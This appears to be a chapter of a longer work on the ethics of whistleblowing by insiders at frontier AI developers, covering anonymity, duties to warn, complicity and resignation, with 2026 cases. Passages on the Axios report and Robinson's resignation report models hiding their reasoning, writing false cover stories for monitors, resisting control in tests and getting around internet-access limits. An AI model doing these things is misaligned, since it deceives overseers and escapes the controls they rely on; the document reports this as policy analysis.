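OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the group investigating the Hugging Face break-in. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety groups. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive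 information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) points out that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An employee who works with evaluators should get written confirmation of what she may share, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists private evaluators as protected recipients.

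Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. The researchers' public letter probably didn't cause the agreements, because OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was already finalising such contracts, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They are more closely connected to the call for a slowdown in September, when Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees and Altman said OpenAI would match it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

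Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer. A team that small will depend heavily on employees to tell it where to look, so it is a promising place for an insider to take a specific concern.

At OpenAI, though, the evaluators may not be able to pass on what she tells them. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An engineer who wants Apollo to report the weapons result should therefore tell its staff which test record to ask for, so that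 they can check the result.

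## Anonymous or named disclosure

The engineer has chosen an official who can act on the hidden weapons result, but she still has to decide whether to sign the report. Her name would help him judge the evidence and let him ask her questions. But if the company finds out she reported it, that could end her career there.

### Degrees of anonymity

| Form | Who knows the insider's name | Who can question the insider |
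|---|---|---|
| Full anonymity | Nobody else | Nobody, unless the channel carries replies |
| Confidentiality | The recipient | The recipient |
| Group statement with some names withheld | Usually some of the other signatories | The public can question only the named signatories |
| Open identification | Everyone | Anyone |

Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* defines a confidential report as one in which the whistleblower gives their name on condition that nobody reveals it without their consent. Newspapers often call such people anonymous sources. Mark Felt, the senior FBI official who helped two *Washington Post* reporters investigate President Nixon as "Deep Throat", was anonymous to readers for decades but not to the *Post*.

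Many channels that promise anonymity don't fully provide it. Berendt and Schiffner (2022), in *Whistleblower protection in the digital age*, describe a web form that asks for no name but records the sender's network address and the time, which together usually identify the sender. Systems built on Tor are much safer, because Tor passes an encrypted message through several computers, none of which holds the whole route. The 2024 "right to warn" letter asked for a *verifiably* anonymous process, presumably because a promise of anonymity is little use to employees who can't check it.

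An insider can give up anonymity later but can't get it back. Edward Snowden first contacted journalists without giving his name, then identified himself when he was ready. An insider who is unsure whether to be named should therefore start by revealing less about herself.

### The case against anonymity

Bok thought the public takes open accusations more seriously because they seem fairer to the accused and let people inspect the accuser's motives. Someone who stays anonymous therefore has a strong obligation to let the accused know about the charge and to supply independent evidence that others can check. In the engineer's case, anonymity could be unfair to a manager accused of hiding a test result. He might want to reply that his accuser left the team before a second test showed the first was wrong, but he can't if he doesn't know who she is.

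In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that leaking state secrets is justified only if the leaker does it openly. Aftergood (2014), in a review of the same title, lists Sagar's other conditions: the leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and be as limited as possible. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Keeping Secrets*, Sagar wants leakers to identify themselves so that the public can examine their motives.

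The Plame leak shows why motives matter. The officials responsible spoke to reporters anonymously, so readers couldn't easily see that they were attacking Plame's husband. Sagar also worries that anonymous leaks damage public debate by turning it into a "battle of leaks and counterleaks". Something similar happened with the letter about Q\*, when unnamed sources contradicted one another and readers had no way to tell which to believe.

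A third objection is that a careless anonymous source faces no consequences. A named employee who raises a false alarm loses her reputation, but an anonymous one can raise another. In a 2009 hearing that Aftergood quotes, Judge T. S. Ellis said he had no problem with people leaking classified information if they were willing to answer for it in court. People who practise civil disobedience traditionally break a law openly and accept the punishment to show respect for the legal system. The argument is weaker for an engineer who reports her company, because her punishment would come from the employer she accuses rather than from a court, and her report to an official may not break any law.

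### Elliston's defence

The philosopher Frederick Elliston examined the objections to anonymity in *Anonymity and whistleblowing* (1982) and defended it where unfair retaliation is likely. He called the demand that a whistleblower come forward "a bully's challenge when issued by the powerful". In a passage quoted by Berendt and Schiffner, he agreed that people have a right to protection against false accusations, which can ruin careers, but denied that they need the accuser's name for this. He thought it enough for somebody to investigate properly whether the accusation is true and make the result widely known.

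Elliston is right that a bad motive doesn't make a true claim false. When Felt identified himself as Deep Throat in 2005, critics could point out that Nixon had passed him over as head of the FBI, but Nixon's cover-up was no less real. Motive can still affect what a source leaves out, so motive matters less if the official can get the whole record.

The accused person's defence also depends on someone investigating. It is reasonable to expect this of an agency that can demand documents, but a newspaper accusation reaches the public before any investigation, and one may never follow. An insider who wants to stay anonymous therefore has an extra reason to go to an official rather than the press, and to avoid naming individuals in anything she gives a reporter.

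Fear of retaliation is common among whistleblowers. The National Communication Association's *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery* reports that the share of American whistleblowers who wanted to remain anonymous rose from 24 per cent in 1980 to 58 per cent in 2010, and that retaliation increased significantly over the same period. Martin (2015) writes in *Strategy for public interest leaking* that anonymity keeps attention on the leak, whereas attention often shifts to whistleblowers who are named. In a later chapter, Martin argues that official protection often fails and that workers would do better to learn how to leak anonymously.

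Sagar concedes that requiring names would deter even well-meaning officials, and he allows anonymous disclosures of gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. But New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013) notes that most disclosures concern only suspected wrongdoing, and in those cases Sagar still wants the public to examine the source's motives. In *Live and Let Leak*, Shafer (2014) found Sagar's recommendations too impractical and restrictive.

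AI risk fits Sagar's exception badly. The harm could be far worse than anything at Abu Ghraib, but the wrongdoing is usually only suspected. The photographs of abused prisoners hardly needed explanation, whereas a model's test score has to be interpreted. The manager's message telling staff to leave the weapons result out of the report is closer to the photographs, since its meaning is fairly plain once someone confirms it is genuine.

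Elliston's argument also raises the question of which rule on anonymity would work best across many insiders. Suppose ten employees each know of a different real danger that threatens 100 expected lives. If they must give their names, three report, and each has a 20 per cent chance of success. If they can stay anonymous, seven report, but each has only a 12 per cent chance because officials trust them less. Anonymity then raises the expected number of dangers averted from 0.6 to 0.84, which saves another 24 lives on average.

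Anonymity may also encourage mistaken reports. If it leads to four more false alarms, each as bad as two deaths, the added harm equals eight deaths and the rule is still worthwhile. If each false alarm instead publicly ruins an innocent manager, which was counted earlier as equal to ten deaths, the added harm equals 40 deaths and the rule does more harm than good. The numbers are invented, but on this reasoning anonymous reports to officials seem much easier to defend than anonymous public accusations against individuals.

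### How recipients treat anonymous reports

*Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (2011), by James Hunton and Jacob Rose, describes a well-known experiment on members of corporate audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts. The members reportedly found an allegation of wrongdoing less credible when it was anonymous, and assigned fewer resources to investigating it. The result is plausible but unreliable, because Hunton's university later concluded that he had fabricated data in other research, and journals have retracted dozens of his papers.

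*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* reports an experiment that varied whether the whistleblower gave a name and whether the investigator could write back. Anonymous whistleblowers seemed less credible than named ones when communication went only one way. When it went both ways, the researchers found no statistically significant difference. Investigators also set aside similar amounts of money to look into anonymous and named reports.

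The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that recipients treat the two kinds of report alike. But the experiment suggests that part of the problem with anonymous reports is that recipients can't ask questions. A secure inbox can fix that, so the European AI Office's tool is better than a form that accepts only one message. Newspaper readers, like the recipients of such a form, can't write back to a source.

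### Small teams and technical claims

Someone is anonymous only within the group who might have sent the message, which computer scientists call the "anonymity set". Berendt and Schiffner point out that the content of a report can shrink this group to one person, however good the encryption is. Suppose 300 employees can open the folder that contains the weapons result, 12 attended the meeting where managers discussed it, and four read the full transcripts. If only the engineer both attended the meeting and read the transcripts, a report that describes the meeting and quotes the transcripts would reveal who wrote it.

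Frontier developers employ thousands of people, but the team testing a model for one kind of danger may be so small that an anonymous report is easy to trace. In figures cited by the Parliament of Australia, 92.5 per cent of large organisations accepted anonymous concerns, compared with 60.7 per cent of small ones, where anonymity is less feasible. AI companies also record who opens sensitive files, which could identify a whistleblower, but an insider can hardly object because the same records help catch people trying to steal model weights.

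Revealing as little as possible protects the source as well as the public. The engineer can leave out the meeting and give only the test's reference number, which many colleagues may know. But the details that identify her also make her believable. "A biologist who marked the answers" is much more convincing than "an employee", but it may describe only two people. If the company identifies her anyway, she may still be legally protected. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers people who report anonymously, are later identified and suffer retaliation, as long as they meet its other conditions.

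A whistleblower's expertise is often part of the evidence for their claim. Blake Lemoine gave his name and explained his reasoning, so readers could judge how much weight to give his claim about LaMDA. The same claim from an anonymous "Google engineer" might have worried people more. In a similar dispute in medicine, Gøtzsche (2022) proposed letting some people write about drug harms anonymously, in *Anonymous authorship may reduce prescription drug deaths*. Healy (2022), in *Whistleblowing without names is hearsay*, expected this to create more problems in the long run than it solved.

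Healy's title is too sweeping if it applies to documents. A genuine record of a test that another biologist can repeat isn't hearsay, whoever supplied it. But a claim such as "this model will soon be impossible to control" depends almost entirely on the judgement of the person making it, so readers need to know who that person is, or at least hear from someone who knows.

### What a trusted intermediary can check

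A reporter, lawyer or independent organisation can learn the engineer's name and keep it from everyone else. The intermediary can confirm that she works at the company and had access to the result, check that the documents are genuine, ask where she might be wrong, and find out whether she has a grudge or a financial interest. The intermediary can then show the result to a biologist with no ties to either side and tell the public what he concluded.

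Disclosing through an intermediary answers much of the case against anonymity. Readers still can't judge her motives, but the intermediary has, and can put the manager's reply to her. The intermediary also risks its reputation if it is careless. This only works if the intermediary says what it checked. Readers learn almost nothing from "sources familiar with the matter", but they can hold a newspaper to "we confirmed the source's role, and two outside biologists reviewed the transcripts".

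A whistleblower who gives her name only to an intermediary still risks exposure, because anyone who learns it may reveal it, by accident or otherwise, and a court may demand it. Judith Miller, a *New York Times* reporter, spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to name a source in the Plame case. A lawyer is a safer first contact than a journalist because a lawyer can usually invoke attorney–client privilege. An intermediary may also lack the skill to check a technical claim, and a source with a respectable job title can still be wrong.

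### The unnamed signatories of 2024

Six of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* withheld their names. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, as were two former employees. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was listed as a current employee.

The missing names did little to weaken the letter's argument. Readers could check its claims about the law themselves, and OpenAI's exit terms had become public the month before. The letter accused no individual and revealed no secret, so nobody needed to confront an accuser.

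The anonymous signatories mainly added evidence that some current OpenAI staff shared these worries. Readers couldn't confirm this, or learn whether the four were senior safety researchers or new recruits in another department. They had to trust the named signatories, who would have damaged their own reputations by inventing colleagues. The four were fairly hard to identify, since OpenAI had employed about 770 people the previous November and the letter contained nothing that only a few of them could know.

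### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios published much more serious claims from unnamed people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. They said these models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written false "cover stories" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

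Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier developers thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company disputed or confirmed the sources' description of the tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios printed no response from executives to the charge that they would put profit before safety.

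| Claim | What a reader could check | What a reader could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than released ones | Both companies had published mathematical results from unreleased models | How large the gap is in other fields |
| The models are hard or impossible to control in tests | Unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face break-in | Which models and tests the sources meant, how often control failed, and which safeguards were on |
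| Some models hide or fake their reasoning | An OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, had openly warned that models can tell when people are watching them | The models' written reasoning, and how researchers knew that it was false |
| Many employees think release would be unsafe | Some staff had voiced related fears under their own names | How many agree, and whether the sources reached their views independently |
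| Executives will choose profit over safety | The companies' public decisions about delays | What executives said in private |

The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) recounts Selsam's warning, along with Evan Hubinger's public statement about the risk of extinction. Such statements make the unnamed sources more credible by showing that well-placed people hold similar views, but they can't confirm what happened in a particular test.

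Mills has an impressive two dozen sources, but readers can't tell how many were employees. For the debate about whether to train new models at all, she cites people both inside and outside the companies. Readers also can't tell which sources ran the tests and which only heard about them. She could have made this clearer without exposing anyone, for example by stating how many sources had seen the results themselves.

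Anonymity also hid the sources' motives. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time in premarket trading that day. There is no evidence that the article caused the fall. But readers couldn't tell whether a source owned shares and stood to lose from alarming news, or worked for a competitor and might have gained from it.

The article still treated the accused fairly by most of the standards above. It named no individual as a wrongdoer, and both companies had a chance to reply. It was easy to justify as a general public warning, though it would have been weak evidence for punishing a particular executive or banning a particular model.

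Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Testifying at a public hearing would end their anonymity, but congressional staff could take their names in confidence, question them separately about the same tests, and ask the companies for the records. The committee could then publish what it had confirmed without revealing its sources.

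## Is there a duty to warn, or only a permission?

Suppose the engineer has good evidence that her managers hid the weapons result, knows an official who can act on it, and can reach him safely. She is permitted to report it, but she might prefer to keep her job and say nothing. De George holds that her silence is wrong only if her documents would convince an impartial observer and she has strong evidence that speaking will prevent the harm. He based the duty on what she could prevent. It could also rest on her own part in the wrong, her job or her profession, and each of these might require someone to report even when De George's conditions are not met.

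### The duty to rescue

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin your clothes, but almost everyone agrees that you must save the child. The blog Ethics Sage describes a "standard theory" that applies the same idea to whistleblowing. On this theory, whistleblowing becomes a duty because people must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice.

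An insider may be like the only passer-by at a pond where a child is drowning. If only six people know about the weapons result, no stranger can report it instead. But the passer-by can see the child and will almost certainly succeed, whereas the engineer has a one in five chance of stopping a release that will probably kill nobody. Her report still saves 20 lives in expectation, but many people feel less bound to reduce a small risk to strangers than to save a child in front of them. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a bias or a real moral difference.

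An insider also stands to lose much more than the rescuer in Singer's drowning-child example, who only ruins some clothes. Suppose reporting would cost her $2 million in salary and shares. If the duty to rescue requires her to give that up to save 20 lives in expectation, it requires her to pay $100,000 per life. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities save a life for several thousand dollars, so the same principle would require anybody with $2 million to give most of it away. Singer accepts conclusions of this kind. Most people don't, and if they are right, the duty to rescue alone obliges an insider to speak only when she would lose fairly little, as may be the case when she can send an official an anonymous report that is hard to trace.

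### Davis's three paradoxes

Davis thought the standard theory conflicts with what we know about actual whistleblowers in three ways, which he called paradoxes. The *paradox of burden* is that, under the theory, people have a duty to prevent harm only when they would lose little by doing so, while real whistleblowers often lose their jobs and friends. Nearly all of them therefore count as heroes who went beyond duty, although many feel they had no choice. The *paradox of missing harm* is that many whistleblowers reveal fraud, waste or a cover-up that threatens nobody's safety. The *paradox of failure* is that those who do reveal a danger seldom manage to prevent it.

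Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, the rocket engineer who opposed the launch of Challenger. Davis concentrates on Boisjoly's later testimony to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. The seven astronauts were already dead and NASA had grounded the other shuttles, so it is hard to say what harm his testimony prevented. He suffered a great deal for it, because his employer, Morton Thiokol, sidelined him. Yet many people would say that he had a duty to tell the commission what he knew.

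### Complicity

Davis explains this by Boisjoly's own involvement. Whistleblowers, in a passage that *Whistleblowing* quotes, are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". On his account, you must reveal what you know to the public, or to someone who represents it, when:

1. you learned it through your work for an organisation;
2. you belong to the organisation voluntarily;
3. you believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
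4. you believe that your work will contribute to the wrong if you don't speak;
5. you have good grounds for both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

None of the conditions on the list requires physical harm, a good chance of success or little personal sacrifice, so the three paradoxes disappear. Davis argues that Boisjoly met every condition. Thiokol was trying to mislead the government about the cause of the accident. Boisjoly had stopped objecting the night before the launch, once his managers would no longer listen, and he had taught them much of what they knew about the faulty seals. If he had kept quiet, they could have used his silence and his knowledge to mislead the commission.

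The theory fits the engineer too. Her managers published a safety report that describes her team's testing but omits what the team found, so her work makes a false reassurance more convincing. The theory also covers reckless conduct that breaks no law, because the third condition requires only a serious moral wrong. The sixth condition, that her belief be true, can be met even when experts disagree about AI and an insider may never learn whether the danger was real. If the wrong is recklessness, the company commits it when it takes the risk, so her belief can be true even if no disaster follows.

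Now suppose that a payroll clerk at the same company finds the result on a printer, and that one untraceable message from him would save as many lives as the engineer's report. He must send it because he has a duty to rescue, even though he contributes too little to the release for complicity to give him a duty to speak. The engineer's complicity explains why she may have to speak even when she would sacrifice more than the clerk would by sending a message.

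In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) defends De George's approach, arguing that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of it or on misreadings of the Challenger and Pinto cases. A defender could point out that De George's conditions for a duty don't require that the whistleblower's sacrifice be small. He also never claimed that everyone who blows the whistle has a duty to, so his view allows that many who fail went beyond duty. And there may have been a harm to prevent in Boisjoly's case, since a commission that misunderstood the seals might have let NASA fly with them again.

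Kline's main objection is that complicity can't explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers, even though disclosures can damage a company's reputation, put its employees out of work and lose its shareholders money. Legislators don't pass whistleblower protections to keep engineers from being complicit. Davis could reply that the state's reason for protecting Boisjoly needn't be the same as Boisjoly's reason for speaking. That answer seems sound, but in giving it Davis would concede that the public's interest in disclosure comes mostly from the harm it prevents.

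Other philosophers have taken up the idea of complicity. Boot (2019), in *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, bases civil servants' obligation to disclose government wrongdoing on it.

### Reporting as part of the job

The arguments from rescue and complicity both treat whistleblowing as an individual's act of conscience, and many of its defenders accept it only as a last resort. Ceva and Bocchiola think this makes it hard to see how anyone could have a duty to blow the whistle. On their alternative, as Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, an organisation is a system of connected roles that works only if people do what their roles require. They therefore see one person's wrongdoing as a failure of the whole organisation, and a colleague's report as the first step in correcting it. For example, an internal investigator who reports corruption is doing her job.

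The duty to report begins earlier if reporting is part of an employee's job rather than a last resort. An employee who has to report only as a last resort can put up with a problem for years before she must act. If reporting is part of her job, she should report the first suppressed test result as routinely as an accountant reports a missing invoice. Treating reporting as part of the job also obliges the company to give staff a safe way to do it, since it can't fairly expect them to report wrongdoing otherwise.

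Jing objects that the view assumes organisations are already transparent and their wrongdoing is isolated. Intelligence agencies don't fit, because they need secrecy and may do wrong systematically. A frontier developer falls in between. The company can probably correct itself if a team leader hides a result, but if the chief executive ordered the result hidden, the people responsible for correcting the failure report to the person who caused it.

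Lawful risks raise a further difficulty. On this view, an organisation fails when someone departs from what their role allows. But if the board has openly approved a dangerous training run, everyone may be acting within their role. An employee who thinks the run is reckless then has to appeal to something beyond the organisation's rules, such as the danger to the public or, at a company with a charter like OpenAI's, the mission the rules are meant to serve.

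### Professional duty

A profession's code could supply such a standard. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, adopted its current code in 2018. It obliges computing professionals to report any signs of risks in a system that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", though according to the code, misguided reports can also do harm. The code calls for extraordinary care with machine learning. A system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment, "or it should not be deployed". Members may also reveal confidential evidence of a violation of the law or the code, but only to appropriate authorities.

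Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) promise to put public safety first and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". Read literally, this is stricter than the ACM's rule, because it contains no "may" and applies even if managers haven't failed to act. But it doesn't specify whom to tell. An IEEE member who promptly told her manager about the weapons result could claim to have kept her promise. Under the ACM's code, she should consider going further if the manager then did nothing.

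These codes probably don't bind AI researchers. Unlike doctors and lawyers, AI researchers don't need a licence that a professional body can take away. Many trained in mathematics or physics and never joined either society, and the ACM's harshest penalty for a member is expulsion. AI research also isn't yet a profession by Davis's definition, under which members must voluntarily organise to earn a living by serving a moral ideal, and must hold themselves to more than law, the market and ordinary morality require.

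The ACM addresses its code to all computing professionals, including nonmembers, but it can't bind nonmembers to a promise they never made. For them, the code is only evidence, though good evidence, of what responsible colleagues expect. Members have promised to follow it, and because they made that promise for the public's benefit, an employer can't release them from it through a confidentiality agreement.

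Licensing AI testers as a profession would also make their refusals more effective. If a civil engineer won't approve an unsafe bridge, her employer can't simply ask another engineer to approve it, because that engineer would be risking a licence too. If a tester at a frontier AI developer refuses to sign a misleading report, the developer can ask another tester, who has no licence to lose.

### When many insiders know

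The tester at the next desk may know everything the engineer knows, and people in a group often leave action to somebody else, as John Darley and Bibb Latané showed in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students talked over an intercom and then heard a recording of someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought that only they could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought that four others were listening.

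Even people who reason carefully may behave like this. In what the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the "volunteer's dilemma", any one of *n* people can secure something worth *B* to each of them, at a personal cost of *c*. If they all choose in the same way and nobody can do better by changing her own choice, each stays silent with probability

(*c* / *B*)<sup>1/(*n* − 1)</sup>

Suppose each insider cares four times as much about averting the danger as about avoiding the personal consequences of reporting it. Someone who knows she is the only witness will report it. With two witnesses, each stays silent 25 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody reports is 6 per cent. With ten, each stays silent 86 per cent of the time, and that chance rises to 21 per cent.

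When several insiders know of the same risk, the better view is that each has a duty to warn until someone has made an adequate report, meaning one that contains the important evidence and has reached a person who can act on it. A colleague's remark that "someone must have told the board" doesn't release anyone from that duty. If each person's duty shrank in proportion to the number of people who knew, the public could be in more danger from a secret shared by ten people than from one held by a single person.

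An insider can meet this duty by making sure that someone else speaks. Ten testers might agree that the one with the best evidence and the least to lose will write to the official, and that two others will confirm what she says. The three then share the burden of speaking, and the official has more reason to believe them.

Whether the duty rests on rescuing others or on not contributing to a wrong makes some difference when a colleague has already acted. If the colleague stopped the release, there is nobody left to rescue and no wrong to contribute to. But if the colleague reported the problem and failed to stop the release, the engineer's work still supports the misleading report, and she may need to correct it even though a second attempt is unlikely to succeed.

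### How much an insider must give up

Hardly anyone thinks that a person is obliged to die to save one stranger, or is allowed to let a stranger die to save a pair of shoes. Losing a career falls between these sacrifices, and there is no formula for how many expected lives saved would oblige an insider to accept that loss. But some sacrifices count for more than others in deciding whether an insider has a duty to warn.

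Losing a job is a much better excuse for failing to warn the public than for continuing to help cause the harm. A van driver who learns that his cargo is poison for a reservoir can't justify driving on by saying he needs the wages, though he might be excused for not testifying afterwards against the violent people who hired him. An engineer with two children and no savings may decide not to go to an official, but she still shouldn't write a misleading summary of the risks.

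Being fired harms some people much more than others. A foreign employee in the United States on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find another employer or leave the country, while a colleague with several million dollars in the bank loses status and interesting work. It would be unfair to judge them by the same standard, and if both know the same facts, the wealthy colleague should be the one to come forward. People also can't escape a duty by making themselves vulnerable, for instance by buying a house they can afford only if they keep their job.

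An employer who threatens to punish whistleblowers gives them a real excuse for staying silent, but becomes responsible for their silence. As legislators make disclosure safer, fewer people can say that it would have required too great a sacrifice, and disclosure that would once have been heroic becomes an ordinary duty.

### Different roles, different duties

If anyone at a frontier developer has a duty to warn, it is the safety researcher who ran the test. She has the best evidence, reporting such results is her job, and the company uses her work to reassure the public.

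An engineer who makes models more capable may contribute more to the danger while knowing much less about it. He has probably never seen the weapons result. His first duty is to find out what the tests showed before he builds on the model, and he can't escape that duty by avoiding the people who know. If they won't tell him, he has reason to object to the secrecy, but he has little to disclose.

Executives who can stop a reckless release have a duty to do so. Warning the public is not a substitute, just as a driver accelerating towards a crowd owes the people in it more than a shouted warning.

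Board members also have powers they can use before they know of anything to disclose. A director can demand the full test results, question the people who produced them and vote to replace the chief executive. She fails in her role if she never asks. The director whom Nathan Labenz approached about GPT-4 apparently hadn't used the model. A director who is outvoted should have her dissent and her reasons recorded in the minutes. If the board then hides a grave danger, she has a strong reason to tell an official, because resigning quietly would leave the company with one less critic.

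According to CIO Wiki, Davis's account covers only current insiders, so a former employee cannot count as a whistleblower. That seems too narrow. If a former engineer's code still trains the company's models, her work still contributes to what the company does. She no longer has a job there to lose, which weakens one excuse for silence. But her information gets old. A fault she saw in March may be gone by September, so she should say when she last had access.

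### Refusing, resigning and warning

| Act | Does the insider stop contributing? | Who learns about the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording an objection | No | Managers, and perhaps investigators later |
| Refusing the work | Largely | Managers and colleagues |
| Resigning silently | Yes, apart from work already done | Nobody new |
| Resigning with a public warning | Yes, apart from work already done | The public, usually in general terms |

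An insider who thinks a decision is dangerous owes at least a written objection. The objection may change the decision, but if it doesn't and she then does the work, she has still helped carry it out. Refusing to do the work is better, and it can be powerful when few people have the necessary skills or when several refuse together.

Even if complicity were the only basis for the duty, silent resignation would often not be enough. The engineer would contribute nothing more after she left, but her test would still lend credibility to the safety report, and only a correction could change that. Silent resignation also does nothing for the people in danger. It can make things worse, because the company replaces someone who objected with someone who doesn't know about the problem.

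People who resign publicly differ in how much they disclose. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, left in 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders (Fortune, 2025). Readers learned what he thought was wrong and whom he blamed. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason for leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*), though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. If he knew of no particular danger, he had no obligation to explain himself. But a letter like that would not fulfil a duty to warn, because nobody could tell from it what to do.

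Even a clear public warning may not be enough. If the engineer resigns and says that her company neglects safety, no official will learn about the weapons result, and the release will go ahead. When someone has to act on a specific hidden fact, the insider's duty is to get that fact to them.

### Staying to exert influence

An insider may do more good by staying than by any of these acts. She can argue for safeguards in meetings that no outsider attends, and if everyone who worries about the danger leaves, only people who don't worry about it will make the decisions. Scott Aaronson was on a two-year leave from his university to work at OpenAI when Leike left, and he decided to stay until the leave ended. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he should spend his remaining months doing his best for AI safety, for example by getting OpenAI to deploy watermarking, a hidden signal that identifies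 text as AI-written.

But this argument can justify giving way every time. An official who gives way today to keep her influence for a more important decision can reason the same way when that decision comes. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the White House, described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed quiet so that they could be effective later. He called this the "effectiveness trap".

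An insider can guard against the trap by deciding in advance what she hopes to change, by when, and what she will do if she fails. Suppose she thinks she has a 30 per cent chance each quarter of persuading managers to restore a safety test. If she is right, she has a 24 per cent chance of failing four quarters in a row and a 6 per cent chance of failing eight. After two years without success, she should suspect that her influence was always smaller than she thought. Aaronson's goal was at least specific enough to check. That August, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had not released its watermarking tool, which had been ready for about a year.

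An employee's reasons for staying also don't justify everything she might do to keep her job. She can keep quiet about her general opinion of the company and remain honest. But if she has to sign a false safety report to keep her seat in the meeting, she adds to the problem she stayed to solve. Staying doesn't rule out speaking publicly either, since some current staff have warned the public under their own names and kept their jobs.

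### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson faced this choice at OpenAI, where he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches. He resigned at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he spent three and a half years there and oversaw the reports for 12 frontier models. He also helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model is too risky to release.

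Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that they get bigger as models improve (Voice of Sikkim, *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*). He cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff (Infobae, *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura*, 2026). Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, whose layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He also wanted new science before anyone builds significantly more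 capable systems, to ensure that models "make safe choices when we aren't looking" (quoted in Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had some evidence for this, because days earlier it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in its own alignment tests. The cancellation doesn't refute Robinson's complaint about how often the company has to catch such problems late, but it shows that the safety tests could still stop a launch.

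Robinson thought he could have stayed and fought for major changes to staffing and culture, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian report that draws on *Business Insider*. But his team was so busy with the next system that it had little time for anything so large. This resembles Thomson's trap, except that the constant work on reports, rather than a need to keep quiet to preserve influence, got in the way. He concluded that the pressure to be careful has to come from outside. The drawback of leaving is that someone else now writes OpenAI's safety reports, and may be less willing to argue with managers about what goes into them.

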